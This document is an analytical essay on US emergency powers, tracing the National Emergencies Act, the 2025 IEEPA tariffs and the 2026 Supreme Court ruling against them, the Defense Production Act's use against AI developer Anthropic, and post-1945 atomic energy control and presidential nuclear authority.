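The last row of the table follows from *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case in which the Supreme Court considered a law that let one house of Congress overrule the government's decision to allow a foreigner to stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto. The reasoning also covered concurrent resolutions, and in 1985 Congress replaced them in the National Emergencies Act with joint resolutions, which presidents can veto.

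Before 1983, a majority of each house (218 representatives and 51 senators if every member voted) could end an emergency against the president's wishes. Now Congress must override a veto if the president objects. That takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so 34 senators who side with the president can keep an emergency in force. The Supreme Court removed Congress's earlier check but left in place the powers Congress had granted expecting to have it. Congress might well have granted less power in 1977 if it had known it would lose that check.

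The other safeguard was annual expiry, but the president decides whether to renew an emergency, so the person who holds the power also decides how long it lasts. That breaks one of the conditions Rossiter set in 1948 for emergency government. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson describes American controls as having declined into routine presidential renewal, with little resistance from Congress or the courts. According to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued its renewal late.

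The National Emergencies Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts that majorities of both houses voted that year to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the southern border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress lacked the votes to override him. Joe Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025. An article on Portside explains that the Senate voted in 2025 to end the emergency used to impose tariffs on Canadian goods, but that this resolution also faced a veto.

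Political pressure can end an emergency even when the formal check fails. In September 2005 George W. Bush used an emergency to suspend wage rules for federal contractors in areas hit by Hurricane Katrina. He revoked it within two months, after a Democratic congressman had used the 1976 procedure to demand a vote. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that Biden signed. But the government was already winding that emergency down, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a president wants to keep one.

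### How many emergencies are in force

The Preamble counted 48 active national emergencies in early 2026. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Every president since has renewed it, and it was still in force in June 2026. The emergency George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 also continues.

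The rise from four emergencies to 48 does not by itself show that the reform failed, because the earlier emergencies were much broader in scope. Before 1976, any declared emergency gave the president access to hundreds of statutes at once. A president must now name the statutes he is using, and most of the 48 emergencies authorise sanctions against a particular government or group, such as people who threaten peace in Somalia or Yemen. The number of available powers may also have fallen. The Brennan Center (2019) counted 136 statutory powers available in a national emergency, compared with the Senate's 470, though the two counts used different definitions.

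Emergencies also end more often than the Iranian case suggests. The Brennan Center lists 89 numbered declarations from November 1979 to July 2025, and roughly half are no longer in force. The emergency over South Africa ended in 1991, near the end of apartheid, and the one over Liberia ended in 2015. Both supported sanctions against a specific target, and presidents had little reason to keep them once that target changed.

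Export controls show how emergency powers can get around a sunset clause. The law controlling exports of sensitive goods was temporary, and it lapsed several times between 1983 and 2001 while Congress argued over its replacement. Each time, the president declared an emergency and used the 1977 act to keep the same rules in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, but Trump still renewed the last of the six emergencies in August 2025.

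Congress itself drove some of the growth in the use of the 1977 act. Sanctions became a common alternative to military action after the Cold War, and Congress has repeatedly passed laws telling presidents to impose them through the act. In those cases, legislators chose the policy and used the emergency power as a convenient way to carry it out. The case for a loss of collective control is much stronger when a president uses the act to do something that Congress has reserved for itself.

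### The tariffs of 2025

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and for 47 years no president imposed one under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump came close in May 2019, when he announced a 5% tariff on Mexican goods that would rise until Mexico curbed migration. He suspended it eight days later, after Mexico promised to do more (Congressional Research Service, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and Tariffs*, 2020).

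On 1 February 2025, Trump cited an emergency over illegal drugs to order tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. On 2 April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The rates then changed repeatedly, and within about a week the total tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145%.

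Seven small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs. The lower courts ruled against the president but paused their decisions, so the government kept collecting them while it appealed. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs.

The case depended on the meaning of the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the act. The government argued that a tariff is an ordinary way of regulating imports, and that since the act lets a president ban imports, it should also allow the milder step of taxing them. It also relied on Nixon's surcharge, because the appeals court in *Yoshida* had read the same words in the 1917 act as permitting tariffs, and Congress had repeated them in the newer act two years later.

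Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax. Many statutes let agencies regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate trading in shares but cannot tax it. The 1977 act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading a taxing power into the act would make part of it unconstitutional. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so explicitly and sets limits, as in a trade law that limits a temporary surcharge to 15% and 150 days. *Yoshida*, a single cautious opinion from a specialist court, had not settled what the words meant.

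Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the plain meaning of "regulate" includes tariffs and that legislators in 1977 would have understood the word that way. His reading has some force, because the ruling lets a president ban all imports from a country but not charge a 1% tariff on them. The distinction still affects who holds power, since a president who can set tariffs alone has a source of revenue that Congress never voted for, while a ban raises no money.

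Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorisation from Congress before claiming a power of vast economic or political importance. Roberts rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency laws and quoted a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of Roberts's opinion is not binding, because the other three justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A president who claims broad power under a different emergency law can therefore still argue that the doctrine does not apply.

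Gorsuch's separate opinion contains the clearest statement of the ratchet argument in the case. If a court reads a doubtful statute as granting the president a power, he wrote, Congress may find the power "almost impossible" to retrieve, because any president has a strong incentive to veto a law that takes it away. The veto protects declared emergencies in the same way. Legislators therefore cannot easily undo a court's decision to defer to the executive in a doubtful case. Until 2026 the courts had often deferred. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an order suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, even though it found that the text of the 1977 act did not authorise the suspension.

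### After the ruling

Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the decision. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, and the justices gave no guidance on refunds, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The courts took a year to stop a use of emergency power that Congress had been unable to stop.

The emergency declarations outlasted the tariffs. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March 2026, a month after the ruling. The Court had decided only what a president may do in an emergency, not whether a decades-old trade deficit counts as one. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that Trump also kept an emergency over Cuba after dropping the tariffs attached to it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* points out that the ruling left open whether a president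 could use the 1977 act to impose economy-wide embargoes or quotas. Kavanaugh thought Trump could reimpose most of the tariffs under other laws, but those laws require investigations or limit a tariff's size or duration.

The history since 1917 only partly fits the ratchet. Congress extended a wartime power to peacetime in 1933 and widened it in 1941. The 1977 act took back some of that power, including most of its domestic reach. But it also gave presidents a law written for peacetime economic emergencies, which Johnson and Nixon had lacked, and *Chadha* then removed the main restraint on it. Presidents came to use the reformed power far more often than the old one. The 2026 ruling ended the power's most far-reaching use and left the rest intact.

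Trump declared the next emergency six months later, on 26 August 2026, over foreign-made equipment in the bulk-power system, the generators and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. He had declared a similar one in May 2020. Biden suspended it for 90 days in 2021, and no president formally ended or renewed it. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), published in the Federal Register, bans purchases of such equipment when the energy secretary finds that the supplier is subject to a hostile foreign government and that the deal poses an undue risk, such as sabotage. The secretary can designate additional governments as hostile.

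This is much closer to what Congress intended in 1977 than a worldwide tariff is, since the threat is foreign and the order blocks transactions. But it also reaches well into the domestic economy, because the secretary may override existing contracts and, after weighing the effect on reliability, order American companies to disconnect or remove equipment they installed years ago.

The Brennan Center has proposed that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress votes to approve it. Legislators who oppose an emergency would then need only to withhold approval, instead of assembling two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Organisations from the American Civil Liberties Union on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right agree that the 1976 act needs reform. But any such change would itself need a president's signature or the same two-thirds majority.

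## The Defense Production Act from the Korean War to AI

Most of the Defense Production Act already lapses unless Congress renews it, as the Brennan Center wants emergencies to do. Congress passed the act in September 1950 to direct American industry towards the Korean War while protecting civilians from shortages and soaring prices. Within three years Congress had let more than half of the act's titles expire. It has renewed the others more than fifty times, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use them against an AI company.

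### Seven titles in 1950, three since 1953

| Title | Power in 1950 | Outcome in 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders ahead of private ones and direct where scarce goods go | Kept |
| II | Requisition private property | Lapsed |
| III | Use loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production | Kept |
| IV | Set prices and wages | Lapsed |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed |
| VI | Limit consumer and property loans | Lapsed |
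| VII | General provisions, including the power to gather information | Kept |

The Act's lapsed titles contained some of its strongest powers. Truman's government froze prices and wages across most of the economy in January 1951. In April 1952 Truman seized the main US steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers thought the requisition procedure in Title II was too cumbersome, so they relied on his constitutional powers instead. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and Justice Jackson gave his warning about emergency powers in that case.

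Higgs's point about agencies and their clients helps explain which titles Congress kept. Companies that receive Title III loans have a reason to defend Title III, and the military wants its orders filled first. Once the war was nearly over, few people had a comparable stake in mortgage limits, and price and wage controls annoyed both businesses and unions.

A lapsed power can return, but only if Congress votes to restore it. In August 1970 Congress added new authority for wage and price controls to a bill renewing the Defense Production Act. Nixon used it a year later, announcing a freeze in the same speech as his import surcharge, and Congress let the authority expire in 1974. The current act does not authorise wage or price controls without a joint resolution of Congress.

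### More than fifty renewals

That restriction is one of four permanent sections of the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The other three protect companies from lawsuits when they obey an order, let competitors cooperate with government approval, and provide for reviews of foreign investment. The rest of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

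Congress has let the act lapse at least twice in the past forty years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the whole Gulf War. George H. W. Bush used older statutes, including the draft law, to keep military priority orders going, much as later presidents used emergency declarations to keep export controls in force. The act lapsed again from 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, until Trump signed a funding law on 12 November.

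Congress has since passed three short extensions of the act. The November law extended it to 30 January 2026, the annual defence policy law to 30 September, and a stopgap funding law to 11 December. The last extension, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence replacing one date with another, between a section on food aid and one on fees for chemical regulation. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Senate passed the whole package 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48.

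Bundling the Defense Production Act's renewal with government funding weakens the act's sunset clause, because a legislator who wanted the act to end in September 2026 could vote against renewing it only by voting against money for the entire government. The clause still gives Congress regular chances to amend the act, but short extensions in large packages make those chances easy to pass up.

### A wider meaning of "national defense"

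The president may use most of the act's powers only to promote the "national defense", so changing its definition changes several powers at once. In 1950 the phrase referred mainly to the armed forces and the atomic programme. A 1980 amendment designated energy a strategic and critical material. Later amendments added preparation for natural disasters, the protection of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and homeland security. Law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the act also covers renewable energy.

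Presidents of both parties have used the wider definition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration put vaccine contracts ahead of other orders and paid companies to make medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Biden later used Title III to support munitions makers after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and to expand clean energy. Trump invoked the same title for minerals in March 2025 and for natural gas in April 2026. In October 2026 the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts doubted the money would lower fuel prices.

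The act's funding has grown as its definition of national defense has broadened. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law. For the 2027 fiscal year alone, the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion, more than twice that total, though Congress may grant a different amount.

In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow calls the act a general-purpose tool that lets presidents subsidise the industries they favour. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) gives a recent example, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. But Congress wrote the wider definition and supplied the money, and some of its members complained in 2020 that Trump was invoking the act too slowly. This history is strong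 evidence of a ratchet in the state's scope, but weaker evidence that elected legislators lost control, since Title III mostly gives companies money that they are free to refuse.

Some recent uses still resemble those of 1950. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) describes a June 2026 effort to rebuild missile stocks that the war with Iran had depleted. Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The act requires that finding before competing companies can make approved production agreements, so the effort probably relies on one of the act's permanent sections.

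### What a president can order a company to do

The government can compel companies mainly through three powers in Title I of the Act. Suppose a factory makes 100 generators a month and has sold them all to private buyers. If the government places a priority order for 30, the factory must deliver those first, and some private buyers have to wait. If the factory has refused to deal with the army at all, the government can use a compelled contract to make it accept the order. Under the allocation power, officials can also decide who gets the remaining 70 generators and on what conditions.

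Title VII adds a power to gather information, which can require a company to report on what it makes and how. All four powers could reach an AI developer, with very different effects:

| Power | What it could mean for an AI developer | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Reports on training, safety tests and security | Biden used it in 2023 |
| Priority orders | The government's requests go first in the queue for an existing service | Well established, including for software |
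| Compelled contracts | The developer must sell to an agency it has turned down | Largely untested |
| Allocation | Officials decide who may use a model or computing capacity, and on what terms | Largely untested |

Government agencies used the act's allocation power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers, and have barely used it since. Exceptions include the Covid-19 pandemic, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected vaccines, test kits and medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court who has studied the act, described the act's broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

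The act does restrict these powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. But he makes these findings himself, and the act otherwise lets him use Title I whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate.

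### From reporting to compulsion

Biden applied the act to AI in October 2023 through an executive order based on Title VII. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about the models' training, their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously). Republicans called this overreach, and Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025, ending the reporting duty after about fifteen months.

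Taken alone, this was a complete reversal. But as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the order also set a precedent. Once a president had used the act on AI companies, it became harder for them to argue that the act does not cover AI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem. Its contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said he would invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused.

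Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, which would have been far more coercive than Biden's reporting rule. Priority orders would not have helped Hegseth much, because Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon and the dispute was over the terms. He would have needed a compelled contract or an allocation order.

### Could the act force Anthropic to drop its limits?

The legal answer depends on whether the government would be demanding an existing product or a new one. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The regulations tend to support him, since a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so the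 executive could remove that protection itself.

If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. The regulations let a company reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, which weakens that argument unless the Commerce Department steps in. The government has a better case under its allocation power, because the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thinks neither side is certain to win, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording gives the government a modest advantage.

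A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York judge refused, finding that the government was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to grant. The comparison is limited, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion.

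An order to retrain a model would also raise a free speech question. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's decisions about how to train a model are editorial choices. If they are, an order to change them might force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends.

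The tariff ruling of February 2026 is also relevant, because judges who apply the major questions doctrine will distrust a claim of vast power based on vague wording. The doctrine helps Anthropic less than it helped the importers, because Congress never mentioned tariffs in the 1977 act, whereas in 1950 it plainly meant to let presidents direct private companies. The doctrine becomes a stronger defence as a demand goes further beyond faster access to an existing product.

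### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth had also called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon formally designated it as one under laws other than the Defense Production Act. The designation lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts. Rozenshtein had already noted that such a designation fits badly with the threat to use the Act, because it assumes Claude is too dangerous for the military to buy, while the threat assumes the military cannot do without it.

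Both positions rest on an objection to a supplier keeping some control over its product after the sale. They still contradict each other, because a government that distrusts Anthropic's influence over Claude would gain little by forcing Anthropic to supply it. Together, though, the two measures put pressure on the company, which could lose the government's business for refusing the terms or lose the right to refuse them.

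Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

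The designations rest on different statutes, so defeating one in California did not free Anthropic from the label. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling against the company still stood in mid-November. The majority's reasoning could also matter to other developers, since any company that updates its models can influence them.

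### How an unused power works as leverage

Disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so a company that thinks an order is unlawful would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which can happen within days. But the government may never have to issue the order, because a company deciding whether to give in considers all the harm a fight could do to it, as well as its chance of winning.

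In an invented example, accepting the government's terms would cost a company $10 million. If it refuses, there is a 60% chance that the government issues an order. Fighting the order would cost $15 million in legal fees and lost business, whatever the result. The company has a 70% chance of winning in court, and if it loses, it must also bear the $10 million cost of the terms.

expected cost of refusing = 0.6 × ($15 million + 0.3 × $10 million) = $10.8 million

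The company saves money by giving in, even though it would probably win. If the law were clear and a lawsuit cost only $5 million, the expected cost of refusing would fall below $5 million and the company would refuse. Vague statutes therefore give officials bargaining power that clear ones would not, as long as lawsuits are expensive. Baker made the same point about the act, writing that the "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result through consultation.

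The dispute with Anthropic is mixed evidence for this. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, though these companies may simply have wanted the contracts. Anthropic refused and went to court over the designation, which suggests that leverage is weaker against a company that objects to a term on principle.

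Successful threats are also hard to find in the historical record, because when a company complies there is no order, lawsuit or court ruling. Counting how often presidents have used the allocation power therefore understates its effect. A standby power can extend the state's scope even between crises if companies know about it and cannot tell how a court would interpret it.

The threat has remained available since February. In September, Morgan Phillips reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026) that Trump believed the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already gave the government power to rein in dangerous AI. But experts said nobody had tested these laws against frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time.

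### Renewal or expiry in December 2026

Congress could narrow the power to compel when it next renews the act. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031. It would also limit Title I's priority powers, which a president can now use without any declaration, to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

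This limit is weaker than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own, and 48 were already in force in early 2026. The limit would still have required the government to name an emergency that its dispute with Anthropic helped to address, and to defend that choice in public.

The bill would loosen control over Title III. The act's fund could carry over $2 billion in unspent money from year to year, instead of $750 million. Agency officials and members of an interagency committee would replace the president in deciding whether aid is justified, though the president appoints or can dismiss most of them. Projects that use purchases and subsidies to address a shortfall now need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million. The bill would instead require only written notice to committees for projects above $100 million. However, it would remove the president's power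 to skip such notices for loans in an emergency.

The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, and in early December Congress was again trying to fit unfinished business into one package. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate leaders wanted to combine a stopgap funding bill with the annual defence policy bill. Congress had used both kinds of bill for recent extensions of the Defense Production Act. House leaders preferred a separate measure to fund the government until 19 March. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the two chambers were still far apart on 7 December, four days before the act was due to expire.

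If the date passes without an extension, the government will lose Title I and most of the act's other powers until Congress restores them. The Gulf War suggests that the military could still have its orders filled first under older laws. Anthropic would no longer face the threat that Hegseth made in February, but the supply-chain designation does not depend on the act and would remain in force.

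## Government control of atomic energy after 1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made permanent a system of control that the army had built in secret during the Second World War. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. Congress later let private companies own and run nuclear power stations, but only the government may make nuclear weapons, and only the president can order their use.

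### A secret project with a hidden budget

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, rested on the president's wartime authority over the armed forces and the money Congress voted for the war, rather than on a statute creating it. Franklin Roosevelt approved research on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved the bomb project in January 1942, and the army ran it under General Leslie Groves. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history for the Energy Department, compares its plants, payroll and workforce to those of the American car industry.

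A December 1942 report reproduced by the National Security Archive (1942) recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress for at least $315 million. Most members never knew what the money was for. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders buried it in larger spending bills and told colleagues not to ask about it. In 1945, three congressmen who worked on those bills demanded details. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that he told them the project was the department's most secret and most important, and that he did not know its nature himself.

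The historian Garry Wills considers the Manhattan Project unconstitutional because only Congress can authorise spending. His claim in *Bomb Power* (2010) that Congress knew nothing and "didn't authorize a single penny" goes too far, since its leaders knew and both houses passed the bills. But a vote for a disguised item is weak consent, and members who did not know the project existed could not investigate it.

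### Military or civilian control

After Japan surrendered, Groves kept running the project for another sixteen months while Congress argued over who should replace him. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have created a nine-member commission with a strong military presence. Groves and the wartime science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

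Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected. They had put up with military control of research during the war and did not want it in peacetime. They particularly disliked the bill's penalties for breaches of security, which included ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Their campaign slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions weak and wanted the army to keep the bombs. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

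Civilians gained less control than the scientists had hoped. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a committee of officers could object to any of the commission's decisions on military matters, and the army or navy secretary could take the objection to the president. The penalties for revealing secrets were also harsher than those the scientists had protested. Anyone who passed on atomic information intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it.

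In 1945 and 1946, the two sides argued over which part of the government should hold its monopoly on atomic energy. Neither proposed giving up the monopoly.

### What the 1946 act did

The act made the commission the owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. This included any material produced in the future. Private owners had to give up theirs in exchange for compensation. The commission also owned every plant that could produce enough of the material for a bomb, and companies needed a licence to buy or sell uranium once it had been mined.

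The act let the commission license private firms to use atomic energy for industry, but not for any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so this restriction alone kept private companies out of nuclear power.

The patent rules also limited private control. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and the act revoked existing patents of that kind, again with compensation. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the commission, normally within sixty days. For peaceful uses, the commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and let others use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

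The act's strictest rule covered information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until an official decides otherwise. Lawyers call this "born secret". According to a history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website, these controls originated in the Manhattan Project, and no earlier American statute had set up a programme to restrict information.

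Congress was better informed about the atomic program than it had been during the war. The act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee was powerful and lasted until 1977. It allowed eighteen legislators to supervise a secret program that only a few leaders had known about in wartime, but most of Congress was still excluded.

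The act also provided for some of its controls to end. Any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the act, and the ban on sharing industrial information with other countries would last only until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The United States had proposed such a system in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activity, and the United States would have given up its bombs in stages. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and refused to give up its United Nations veto over punishments for violations. The plan had failed by early 1947. Even if it had succeeded, control would have passed to a body further from American voters.

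### What Congress gave back in 1954 and after

The monopoly soon lost part of its purpose. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1954 American companies wanted to build reactors and allies wanted help with theirs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and operate reactors under licence and allowed the government to share more information with friendly countries. Firms still had to use government-owned fuel until Congress dropped that rule ten years later.

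| Control in 1946 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Government ownership of reactors that could produce bomb material | Ended in 1954; private owners need a licence |
| Government ownership of all fissile material | Ended in 1964; private owners need a licence |
| Government ownership of uranium enrichment | The government sold its enrichment company in 1998 |
| No patents on weapons or on producing fissile material | Since 1954 the ban has covered only weapons |
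| All atomic information secret until released | Still in force; since 1954 the law has required regular review of what can be released |
| No private manufacture of atomic weapons | Still in force |

The first three rows together show a large reversal in the state's scope over 52 years. At each step Congress replaced government ownership with licensing, so the government kept the power to decide who may own a reactor and how they run it. In 1975 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

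The reversal did not extend to weapons. Current law (as reproduced by OpenJurist) still bars patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. No president or Congress has seriously tried to loosen the controls on weapons, and few people would want them to.

### How one person came to decide

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began after the first two bombs had fallen. Truman took little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima, which Groves drafted and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved on 25 July 1945. Groves later called Truman's role "one of noninterference". The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in a recent book that Truman believed the targets were mainly military, according to The Cipher Brief's review, *The Burden of the Bomb*.

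On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". According to one cabinet member's diary, Truman told the cabinet that day that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

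The 1946 act did not say who could order a nuclear strike. It let the president direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". Stephen Holmes, in *Bomb Power* in the London Review of Books, reads this clause as a grant of unsupervised authority. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an essay on the website President and the Bomb, disagrees, noting that no statute assigned the decision to anyone and that a 1950 White House statement was wrong to claim that only the president could authorise the bomb "by law". The essay reads the text more accurately, since the clause is about handing weapons over. Holmes is closer to how the clause worked in practice, because the commission held all the bombs and the armed forces could not use them until the president ordered their transfer.

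In May 1948 the secretary of the army asked who should decide whether to use atomic weapons, and named the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, as one possibility. That July, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use them. In September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, an internal policy paper that left the decision to the president. Congress never voted on it.

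Truman's physical safeguard of keeping complete bombs out of military hands disappeared under Dwight Eisenhower. The military held no more than nine during Truman's presidency, but by the time Eisenhower left office in 1961 it held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000. Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use the weapons in certain emergencies. Later presidents narrowed those arrangements, and from the 1960s locks on the weapons prevented anyone from using them without a code.

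The reason for giving the president this authority also changed. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how Truman took the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the army to make another attack less likely. Today, defenders of the president's authority mainly argue that one person can respond before incoming missiles land. A missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive, which leaves a president only a few minutes to decide. John F. Kennedy saw no logical reason for a president to make this decision, saying in 1962 that "history had given him this power."

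### Attempts to share the decision

Britain was the first to lose its say in whether the United States used the bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use it against a third country without the other's consent, but the United States had dropped that commitment by 1948. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for a written promise of consultation in 1950, President Truman would say only that he hoped to keep him informed. An agreement with Britain in 1958 and NATO guidelines in 1962 promised consultation, but the agreement's promise depended on the circumstances and the guidelines applied only "if time permits".

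Attempts within the United States have achieved even less. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced in January 2025, would require Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters proposed in May 2025 that the defence secretary should have to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general's certification, except when the country is under attack. None of these proposals has become law. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members of Congress have signed on to such bills, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

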